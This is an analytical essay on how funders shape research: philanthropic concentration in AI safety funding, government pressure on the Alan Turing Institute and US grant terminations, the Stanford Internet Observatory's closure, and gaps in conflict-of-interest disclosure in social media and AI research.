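FTX's influence on Lightcone continued after its funding ended. FTX had not paid for Lighthaven, but Habryka says it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so he never planned for the campus to cover its own costs. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it, which left it with interest payments of $1 million a year. Fortunately, demand for the venue was much higher than expected. Lighthaven earned about $1.8 million in 2024, and Habryka expected it to break even in 2025.

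The Future Fund had also made the field look less dependent on Good Ventures than it was. The anonymous respondent said that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening", and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the delay in finding other donors. Habryka went further, saying that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building systems to bring in more funders. Another participant questioned this, arguing that Tallinn was already supporting one of those systems and could have paid for the rest.

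### Coefficient Giving's share

The figures below show how heavily AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving. They come mainly from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which relies on public information and its compiler's best guesses. They leave out funding from governments and companies, and count some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
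| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200–350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Others listed | $29 million | About $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the total in 2025, or about 70% if its own figure of $351 million is right. Its share is expected to fall to 56% in 2026, or 61% if Manifund's lower forecast for Longview is correct, even as its spending more than doubles. Much of the new competition comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which also has a conflict of interest because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Good Ventures has a financial interest in Anthropic.

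These shares describe who directs the money, and someone else may have provided it. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice what those donors had given the year before. Moskovitz and Tuna have still provided most of the $7 billion that the organisation has given away since it began, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

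In 2025, Coefficient Giving publicly called for more funders in the field, admitting that it and Good Ventures provided a "concentrated share" of the money and that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was glad that another fund had acted sooner. It also estimated that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next-best AI safety grants. That estimate may be generous, because Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors. If it is accurate, it suggests that Good Ventures' exclusions left some very good projects short of money.

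Many grantees want to get less than half of their money from any one source, which makes a new donor especially valuable. If a nonprofit follows a strict 50% limit and has raised $500,000 elsewhere, it can accept up to $500,000 from Good Ventures, and each further dollar from another donor lets it accept one more. But if a donor who gives $100,000 leaves, the nonprofit must also turn down $100,000 from Good Ventures or break its own limit.

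More donors may soon arrive, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been planning to go public, which would give many of their employees and early investors money to donate. Smith cites an estimate that the two listings could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, though nobody knows how much of it would go to AI safety.

New donors will not necessarily make the field's decisions less concentrated. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says the problem is that dozens of philanthropists want to give but most of their money depends on a very small number of advisers. If ten donors follow the same adviser, a nonprofit may appear to have ten sources of income and lose all of them when the adviser changes its mind. To know how long its reserve would last, the nonprofit has to total its income by adviser as well as by donor.

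## Government funders and changes of direction

Governments also withdraw from research, and they have more ways to do it than foundations do. Because they spend taxpayers' money, they can reasonably ask what the public gets for it. It is hard to tell when a government is directing its money and when it is interfering with what researchers find.

### The tools governments have

The mildest tool is setting priorities for future grants. In its 2025 Spending Review, the British government allocated £38.6 billion to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), its main research funding body. UKRI describes its new strategy as "aligned with government priorities". Researchers whose subject is no longer a priority find it harder to win their next grant, but they keep the one they have.

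A government can also review core funding, which pays for an institution's general running costs. Reviews are normal for long grants, and they also give the institution's leaders a reason to anticipate what the reviewers want to see.

Ending a grant early is much more disruptive. Agencies have always been able to do this when researchers commit fraud or fail to do the work. American regulations also allow it if an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities" and the award's terms permit termination on that ground. So if a new administration changes an agency's priorities, the agency can use such terms to stop a project that is going as planned.

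Finally, a government can write conditions into its agreements. In August 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to put political appointees in charge of reviewing new grants, and to add terms that let the government end a grant for its own convenience. A researcher who signs such a grant accepts the risk that it will be ended early, though few have enough other funding to refuse.

None of these tools is improper in itself. A department that wants AI to find faults in power grids can pay for that and decline to pay for research on medieval poetry. But if the laboratory it funds discovers that the system misses half the faults, and the department tells the laboratory to leave this out of the paper, the department is interfering with a finding.

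Many disputes fall between these two examples. Suppose a government stops paying for tests of whether hiring software discriminates against women and starts paying for tests of whether chatbots favour left-wing opinions. Both are good questions, and nobody has altered a result. But the change in funding creates a selection effect. After five years, there will be many papers about one kind of bias and few about the other.

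British law offers some protection through the Haldane principle. Ministers may set broad priorities, but decisions on individual proposals should follow an assessment of their quality, such as peer review. The principle gives much less protection to an institute whose whole mission a minister wants to change than to a researcher whose proposal a minister dislikes.

### The Alan Turing Institute before the minister's letter

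The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity, not part of the government. Its legal purpose is "the furtherance of education for the public benefit" in data science, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Its members are five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that pays its core grant. The universities can nominate trustees, but the board makes the final decision, and an independent chair has the casting vote. Charity law requires the trustees to pursue the charity's purpose, so even when they agree with government policy, they may not simply carry it out.

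The institute's finances gave it less freedom than its constitution did. In May 2024 EPSRC awarded the institute £100 million over five years, starting at £18 million a year and rising to £22 million. In the year to March 2025 the research councils provided £22.7 million of its £49.0 million income. Another £14.4 million came through a subsidiary that receives income from the institute's defence and security partnership, so defence was already an important source of money before any minister asked the institute to do more defence work.

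The institute's free reserves of £11.1 million could have replaced the core grant for about seven months, roughly as long as the hypothetical nonprofit could last after losing its main philanthropic funder. The institute was also running a deficit of £9.2 million, which was a reason to cut projects regardless of its strategy.

Criticism of the institute was well established by then. In April 2024 a panel of independent experts found clear value in its work and recommended five more years of funding, but called its governance structure a "hindrance", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). The panel judged that some programmes duplicated work elsewhere, and that financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute spent all its public money. Tony Blair and William Hague had gone further and recommended winding down its functions.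 In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted it "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

The Alan Turing Institute had already decided to narrow its work. It wrote of Turing 2.0, its 2023 strategy, "We will do fewer things" (Alan Turing Institute, 2024). At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders. Early in 2025, the institute announced it was closing 21 projects and reviewing five more, according to National Technology News' *Tech minister tells Turing Institute to ‘shift focus towards defence and security’*.

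When members of the House of Lords raised the closures on 19 May 2025, the science minister, Lord Vallance, said the earlier review had found the institute spread thinly across a broad area (Parallel Parliament, *Science and Innovation*, 2025). The government called the institute "an independent organisation" and the changes an internal matter (Westminster Brief, *Science and Innovation*), but it took a different approach within weeks.

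### Peter Kyle's letter and the institute's reply

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the cabinet minister for science and technology, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute (ATI). The Independent's *Chief of UK’s leading AI institute resigns after staff unrest* quotes him as writing that defence and national security projects "should form a core of ATI's activities". The institute's other work "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Kyle also asked for careful thought about whether the institute's executives had a suitable background.

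In his letter, he made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" and said the institute's longer-term funding could be reviewed the following year. But he also wrote that the institute should keep receiving the money it needed to carry out its reforms, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

Staff and journalists later described this as a threat to withdraw the £100 million, which goes somewhat further than the published quotations, since those concern future money. EPSRC's grant also included a midway review, so the institute would probably have faced one in 2026 anyway. Still, this was funder pressure, because Kyle tied funding to a condition and suggested changing the people in charge. There is no sign that he asked anyone to alter or withhold a finding.

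The government argued that the institute's reforms had not gone far enough. Vallance said in a written answer that the institute still had to move away from a broad portfolio of projects, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Kyle's department said the institute was "heavily reliant on public funding", which made it fair for the government to have some input. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, welcomed the change, though his company supplies software to the British armed forces and would have an interest in more military AI.

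Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objected to using a defence focus as cover for the institute's management failures, and to making defence almost its only subject. He didn't think a defence focus was "inherently problematic". He told Times Higher Education (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025) that the country needed a body that could give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. His concern is serious because the government buys and uses AI systems itself, and its suppliers are unlikely to offer such advice.

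In August employees sent an anonymous complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the institute's leaders of misusing public funds, presiding over a "toxic internal culture" and failing to deliver the charity's mission, according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. They also wrote that Kyle's letter had set off "a crisis in governance", and that the institute could collapse if it lost its government grant.

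The institute replied that it had not seen the complaint and was making substantial changes to fulfil its national role. It added that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint to UKRI had found no concerns. However, Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that UKRI said it had passed the earlier complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team. The finding is less reassuring if the institute chose the investigator.

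An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) defended Kyle and attributed the complaint to people whose projects the institute had cut. That might explain why they complained, but it does not show whether they were right about the money or the culture.

By 5 September the Charity Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case. This is less serious than a statutory inquiry and is not a finding against anyone. The commission can end such a case by advising the trustees, and it does not always publish a report.

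Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, published their answer to Kyle on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" defence and security work and called this "our duty", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They had also set up a working group with government officials, The Stack reported. Environment and health research would continue "where this work can support the government's missions" and the interests of philanthropic and private funders.

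Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, although the institute's accounts date it to 27 August. She said the transformation was nearly complete and it was the right time for new leadership, according to the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*. Kyle's letter probably made her position harder, but her staff had been calling for change for nine months. Kyle lost his post in a cabinet reshuffle in September.

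### What the letter changed

The dates don't support *Computer Weekly*'s link between Kyle's letter and the end of 78 research projects. The institute's annual report for the year to March 2025 describes a review of more than 100 projects and decisions to "close, spin out or complete" 78 of them. The trustees signed the report in December 2025, and parts of it describe events after March, so it doesn't prove that the decisions were made that year. But in April 2025, three months before the letter, the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. That leaves 82, close to the 78 in the report.

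The figure of 78 also makes the cuts sound more abrupt than they were, because it includes projects that finished or moved elsewhere. A *Financial Times* report from March, reposted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*, said the institute would shut or offload almost a quarter of its 101 initiatives. That is close to the 21 closures and five reviews the institute announced.

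Innes did, however, attribute the cuts partly to conditions that EPSRC, a public funder, set after the independent review. EPSRC had therefore pushed the institute to narrow its work before a minister told it what to work on.

| Area | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Only 22 of 104 to continue | No clear evidence of further large cuts |
| Defence and security | One of three main areas | The government's first priority for the institute |
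| Health and environment | The other two main areas | To continue where they suit the government or other funders |
| Digital society and policy | A research programme under external review | A smaller role, responding to requests |
| Leadership | Staff had declared no confidence | The chief executive resigned, and the board considered adding defence expertise |

The fourth row is the hardest to explain. The cancelled projects included work on online safety and health inequality. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, the long-standing directors of a programme that helped the public sector use AI, left the institute in July. Leaders reportedly told staff in September that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. If so, the government's preferences influenced this decision, although the external review had started earlier and may have mattered more.

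The institute now says its digital society and policy staff will work "flexibly in response to demand". This could make their research more useful, but a team that waits for government requests is unlikely to start a study that ministers would rather not see.

### The institute in 2026

The push towards defence continued after Kyle left. In April 2026 UKRI published the results of its midterm review, which found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also wanted the institute to agree a value-for-money framework with EPSRC and bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny. External scrutiny could protect the institute's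 independence if the advisers are free to say that a government priority makes for poor science.

Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reported that Gurr left around the same time to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and that the institute had named George Williamson to become chief executive in May. UKRI asked for a new plan by September, followed by an independent assessment. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress".

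That is good news for the institute's funding, but it can't show whether the projects the institute gave up were worth keeping, because a value-for-money review covers the work an institution still does.

### Terminated research grants in the United States

The US government acted much faster and on a much larger scale. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of suppressing Americans' speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. On 18 April the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced it was ending awards that did not fit its priorities, including some on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. The NSF ended more than 1,000 grants that spring.

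NSF said it would not support research aimed at combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech "in a manner that advances a preferred narrative". It also said its efforts to broaden participation in science should not favour some groups at the expense of others. The administration held that earlier officials had used these grants for political ends and that it was restoring neutrality.

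Researchers replied that studying false claims is different from suppressing them. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the cancelled grants included one at the Rochester Institute of Technology for a tool to detect AI-generated images and videos, and one at Kent State University on people who pose as ordinary users to manipulate social media. A platform could use a detector to decide what to remove, so the administration's concern has some basis. But a court or a newspaper could also use it to check evidence, and cancelling the grant stops both uses.

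The effect on AI bias research is harder to measure because NSF's announcement did not single it out and there is no official count of the grants affected. A study of whether an algorithm treats racial groups differently could easily look like a diversity project to an official searching for certain words. A researcher who knows this may rename the study or drop it, and the public would lose the findings only if the study were dropped.

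Researchers also objected to how NSF ended the grants. Reviewers had already judged the projects worth funding, and many of the projects were partway through, with students and staff depending on the money. In its notices, NSF gave the standard reason that the awards no longer served its goals or priorities, and did not explain what was wrong with each project.

Several groups went to court, with mixed results:

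- **University of California researchers.** In June 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore their grants. She found that ending grants by form letter was probably arbitrary, and that ending others for their connection to diversity was probably unlawful discrimination against a viewpoint. On 21 August an appeals court refused to suspend her order.
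- **A group of 16 states.** On 1 August John Cronan, a federal judge in New York, refused to make NSF restore grants to the states' universities while their case continued.
- **Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).** On 21 August the Supreme Court ruled by 5 to 4 that NIH did not have to restore its terminated grants for the time being, because challenges to terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

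The Supreme Court's reasoning threatened the part of Lin's order about form letters more than the part about free speech. The reasoning also matters in practice because the Court of Federal Claims mainly awards money, and a laboratory that wins compensation after two years will already have lost its doctoral students.

Universities had more success fighting a different cut. In February 2025 NIH tried to cap what it pays towards indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, at 15% of a grant's direct costs. For a university with a negotiated rate of 60%, this would reduce the payment on a project with $1 million in direct costs from $600,000 to $150,000. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University told Goldman that the damage would spread to AI research funded by foundations and companies, since all projects share the same infrastructure. Twenty-two states sued, and a federal court blocked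 the cap temporarily and then struck it down. An appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026.

### New wording at the AI Safety Institute

The government can also steer researchers without giving them grants. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that helped it develop ways to test AI. Members signed a cooperative research agreement and contributed their own time and expertise. In return, they could take part in work that might influence national standards.

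In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them. NIST had also removed an invitation to help identify models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, along with references to labelling AI-generated content and tracking its origin. It now asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", and emphasised human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

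This followed a January order in which Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had for far too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

One researcher who worked with the institute told *Wired* anonymously that ordinary users would end up with unfair and unsafe AI. The new wording alone is not enough to judge whether that prediction will come true. Members could still study discrimination outside the consortium, and political bias in language models is measurable and a legitimate subject of research.

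But the change is hard to defend as a move to neutrality. If NIST wanted to test models for every kind of unfair treatment, it could have added political bias to the list and kept race and gender. By removing race and gender, it showed members which results the government wants to hear about, and a member that hopes to work with the government later may well act accordingly.

### The end of the Stanford Internet Observatory's election work

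In other cases, officials who aren't acting as funders pressure researchers. The Stanford Internet Observatory began in 2019 under Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, with $5 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. It studied how people misuse online platforms. During the 2020 election it worked with the University of Washington and others to track false claims about voting, and reported some posts to the platforms.

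Republicans in Congress accused the researchers of helping the government censor conservatives. Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Stanford's records in 2023. His committee argued that federal agencies had used the universities to get lawful speech removed. The critics had some evidence, since the idea for the election project came from students who had interned at the federal cybersecurity agency. The researchers replied that they chose what to report and the platforms decided what to do about it. By the researchers' own count, the platforms acted on about 35% of the links they shared, most often by adding a label.

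Stanford also faced three lawsuits, including one by activists who said the project had led platforms to censor them. Two of the plaintiffs, Jill Hines and Jim Hoft, had joined *Murthy v. Missouri*, a separate case against the federal government. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that case because the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them harm. It did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

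Earlier that month the technology newsletter *Platformer* had reported that Stanford was dismantling the Observatory. Stamos had already stepped down as director. Stanford did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, and told some remaining staff to look for other jobs. *Platformer* also reported that the lawsuits and investigations had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees. Jordan celebrated the news as a victory for free speech.

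Stanford disputed this account, saying it had not shut down or dismantled the Observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants were about to run out, and that work on child safety, a research journal and an annual conference would continue under new leadership. In the same period, it said it was "deeply concerned" that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling legitimate research.

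Both accounts could be largely true. A centre that depends on a few start-up grants must find new money when those grants end, and donors may hesitate to pay for a project that could get them subpoenaed. Stanford's explanation accounts for the lack of money better than for the choice of which research to keep. Child safety research has support from both political parties, and election research had attracted the lawsuits.

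Researchers at the University of Washington faced the same congressional investigation as those at Stanford but went on to study rumours about the 2024 election, so the investigation did not make it impossible to continue. The Washington group's leader, Kate Starbird, was a professor, whereas DiResta was on the staff at Stanford, as Joan Donovan was at Harvard. It is hard to say how much tenure helped, because the Washington and Stanford groups also had different sources of money.

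Stanford could settle the question by releasing its correspondence with the Observatory's donors and the budget it considered for the 2024 election. If donors offered to pay for election research and the university declined, its explanation would be much less convincing.

### Governments and philanthropists as funders

People who lose government support have more ways to object than people who lose foundation support. Members of Parliament questioned ministers about the Turing Institute, and UKRI published its conclusions about the institute's performance. Good Ventures refused to list the areas it was leaving, and nobody could make it do so. The University of California researchers could also argue that the government had violated their right to free speech. The US Constitution does not limit private foundations in this way, so a grantee would usually have no case if a foundation declined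 to renew its funding.

These protections worked best when the government announced a rule, such as the cap on indirect costs. They worked less well when it ended individual grants, and hardly at all when it changed the wording of an agreement, because a researcher who decides not to propose a study because of the new wording has nothing to appeal.

Government funding is also hard to replace because there is so much of it. If NSF stopped funding computer science at US universities, businesses and nonprofit organisations would have to give about four times as much as they do now to make up for it. By contrast, when Good Ventures stopped funding a few small areas, a single wealthy donor could in principle have taken its place.

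Governments can also change during a grant. The Turing Institute received its £100 million grant, which runs until March 2029, under a Conservative government and its instructions on defence under a Labour one. Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Britain had a new government, led by Andy Burnham, which was asserting its own views on research. In the United States, NIST rewrote its agreement about a year after the consortium began. Philanthropists can change course just as suddenly, as Good Ventures did twice in 15 months, but they do not face elections every few years against opponents who promise to reverse their policies.

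A change of government can restore funding for a subject as well as end it, but a new government can't quickly rebuild a team that has dispersed. Governments could avoid much of this damage by applying new priorities only to new grants. They would still control where the money goes, and researchers could finish existing projects without worrying about who will win the next election.

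## What conflict-of-interest disclosures reveal and miss

Readers can allow for a funder's influence only if they know who the funder is. Journals and conferences therefore rely heavily on disclosure, which takes little effort and lets researchers keep their funding. But disclosure depends on authors' honesty and memory, and on what the journal or conference asks them to declare.

### What authors have to declare

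Leading science journals differ in how far back authors must disclose past jobs, grants and collaborations. *Nature* requires authors to declare competing interests from the past three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). A researcher whose Google grant ended four and a half years ago would therefore have to disclose it in *Science* but not in the other two.

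The disclosure rule at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, covers computing power as well as money. Authors whose papers are accepted must publish two lists covering the 36 months before submission (NeurIPS, 2026). The first is of outside support for the work itself, including staff, data, hardware, cloud computing and programming help. The second is of other financial relationships with any organisation "broadly relevant to the work", however small the sums. The rule's examples include part-time jobs, sabbaticals at companies, lecture fees, travel and donated hardware.

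Authors must name their funders but don't have to give the amounts or terms. A paper could comply by thanking a company for funding a benchmark without mentioning that the company owns it. Epoch's first acknowledgement of OpenAI also left out ownership. According to NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*, authors list their funders only after acceptance, presumably because the list could reveal who wrote an anonymous submission. Reviewers therefore usually judge a paper without knowing who funded it.

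NeurIPS tries to keep reviewers away from papers by their relatives, their doctoral advisers or students, and anyone who has recently shared an employer or co-written a paper with them. Part-time consulting counts as employment, but research grants are not among the listed conflicts. A professor with a large Google grant could therefore review a paper by Google employees, unless the professor chose to report the grant as an additional conflict.

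The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, tells readers less about conflicts of interest. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires authors, reviewers and editors to declare their conflicts confidentially when a paper is submitted. Authors may name their funders in the acknowledgements. The association's reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, also requires all authors to keep an accurate history of their affiliations on the OpenReview website, and rejects papers that break this rule.

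| Where the paper appears | Period covered | Who sees the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | 3 years | Readers |
| *PNAS* | 4 years | Readers |
| *Science* | 5 years | Readers |
| NeurIPS | 36 months before submission | Readers, once the paper is accepted |
| ACL conferences | Defined in a separate policy | The people running the review |

### Undeclared ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied how well authors follow such rules in 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for ties between the 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, each of which owns a social media platform. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scientific papers, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked every job and grant by hand against another source. A paper counted as tied if at least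 one author had a recent enough tie to any of the four companies, whether or not the paper discussed that company's platform.

| What the search found | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie mentioned anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| A disclosable tie, whether or not the paper mentioned it | 49% |

On these figures, about six in ten of the papers with ties gave readers no sign of them. Authors declared no competing interests in 227 papers, but about 95 of those papers (42%) had a disclosable tie.

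Some of these authors may have made an honest mistake, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason ties went undeclared. The most common tie was a past collaboration with company employees, and an author might not think that writing a paper with someone at Google three years ago counts as a competing interest. If such mistakes were the main explanation, collaborations would make up a larger share of the undeclared ties than of the declared ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar mix of jobs, grants and collaborations in both groups. They also found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

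Only 21% of the authors had a tie, but a paper counts as having a tie if any of its authors does. Meta had ties to 14% of authors, Google to 8%, Microsoft to 6% and X to 1%. If each year of funding from or collaboration with one company counts as one company-year, the average author had 1.27 and one author had 33. The study reports that 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all company-years. Their share was probably larger, because the study also reports a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of 0.919, which is mathematically impossible with a share that low.

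Almost all authors with six or more papers in the sample had a tie, so an editor who wants an experienced and independent reviewer has few people to ask. The study can't show whether companies seek out prominent researchers or whether access to companies' data helps researchers become prominent.

Tied papers received about twice as much attention as the others in citations, policy documents, news reports and social media posts. They also covered somewhat different topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five groups by the sources they cited. Tied papers were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, and about average in number, as a share of papers, in research on mental health, social networks and political behaviour.

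One would expect this pattern if companies were steering attention away from their products and towards users, the "industrial distraction" that the same researchers had described about three months earlier. One would also expect it if companies under public criticism for false news paid for research on it. The study did not test whether tied papers reached conclusions more favourable to the companies than untied papers on the same topic. Such a difference would be much better evidence of bias.

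### Editors, reviewers and the 80% estimate

The researchers also identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers. Of them, 34% had a disclosable tie, and those with ties handled 35% of the papers. None of the published papers mentioned an editor's ties, although the editors may have told the journal about them privately.

The contrast between 34% of editors and 21% of authors is less striking than it looks, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs but not authors'. The public sources they used for authors showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The search must therefore have missed many authors' grants too, and 49% is probably an underestimate. It may not be far off, though, because many of the missing grants could belong to authors already counted as having ties.

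Tied editors also handled papers by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases, or roughly six papers, while untied editors never did. Journals expect editors to step aside from such papers whether or not a company is involved. Six papers are too few to generalise about tied editors.

Most reviewers are anonymous. Of the 82 whom the journals named, 29.9% had a tie recent enough to disclose. These 82 had agreed to be named, so they may not be typical.

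From these figures, the study estimates that 79.9% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. A simple calculation gives a slightly higher figure of 83%. An author or editor had a known tie in 194 of the 295 papers, which leaves 101. If each of those had two reviewers, and each reviewer had a 29.9% chance of a tie, about 51% of them (1 − 0.701²) would have at least one tied reviewer. That adds about 51 papers, for a total of 245.

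The study's main text does not explain the difference. The study's figure would fit if about 23% of the reviewers had ties, and its uncertainty range of 74% to 85% includes both results. The assumptions about reviewers matter more. If papers by authors without ties tend to go to reviewers without ties, the true figure is lower. If every paper had three reviewers, the simple calculation would give 88%.

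Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured ties to industry rather than influence, so their conclusion that no more than one paper in five is likely to be "independent of industry influence" is too strong. The other 80% includes papers led by company employees, but also papers whose only connection to a company is one anonymous reviewer's grant from several years ago.

The figures for social media research can't be taken as an estimate for AI research as a whole. Social media researchers depend on companies for data about users, while many AI researchers can download an open-weight model and study it without anyone's permission. But Google, Meta and Microsoft are important funders of AI research, and a similar search in that field might well find many undeclared ties. Outsiders can't easily check the social media figures, because the researchers did not release data that would identify individuals.

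Their own declaration is a good example of detailed disclosure. It mentions conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta, a paid talk at Amazon, a $50,000 Meta grant from which the researcher involved received no money, and Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong. They recommend that independent researchers be equally specific, by stating that they have had no funding from, collaboration with or employment at any social media company. The usual phrase, "no competing interests", appears on so many papers with industry ties that readers can learn little from it.

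### Company authors in language-processing research

The best large count of company ties in AI research covers author affiliations, which readers can already see. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers from ACL conferences, journals and workshops between 2000 and 2024, and found at least one company-affiliated author on 27.65% of them. Only 2.68% came entirely from company authors, so most of the papers with a company author were collaborations. The share with at least one company author stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still more than a third in 2024. It varied by venue, from 18% at workshops to 35% at EMNLP, a leading conference.

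An affiliation appears on the first page of a paper, so nobody concealed these conflicts. But counting affiliations misses grants, consulting work and shares. In the social media sample, affiliations alone would have revealed only about one in six of the papers with industry ties. The proportion could be quite different in language processing, where companies publish much more of the research.

Bosten and Kleinberg propose that the ACL require a short statement of any conflict and its nature, as many journals do. The association's confidential declarations help organisers choose reviewers but don't help readers. Outsiders also can't compare them with public records, which was the most revealing test in the social media study.

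### Experts who advise governments

Disclosure rules apply to papers in particular journals and conferences, but much of what experts write for policymakers appears elsewhere. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies that future AI regulation might affect, including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs.

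In October 2024 the article gained a disclaimer that "several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation" and that the piece reflected their personal views, not those of any organisation. This answers a suspicion that they were speaking for their companies, but a legislator still cannot learn from it which authors might lose money from regulation, or how. Casper and colleagues say the conflicts therefore remain undisclosed, and they are right on this point, since listing the affiliations would have taken one more sentence.

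Casper and colleagues go further in calling the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive they do not demonstrate. A founder's role at a well-known company is usually public knowledge, and academics often list only their university. Casper and colleagues were also arguing against the article's position. The omission is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't make the argument for stronger evidence wrong, and twelve of the authors were not accused of leaving anything out.

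The United Nations has had a similar dispute over its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and advises governments. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up the panel, lists independence among its principles. Governments had disagreed about what independence should mean for their own role. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel, and richer countries opposed any such link.

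When the UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel, Ukraine's representative said that the expert nominated by Russia helped run a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. A search for company grants would miss such a tie to a government.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report, published in 2026, named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of this funding, or its members' interests. They also noted that the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those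 members' integrity and said the gaps were "not evidence of capture", but they objected that readers could not tell how the panel had chosen its priorities.

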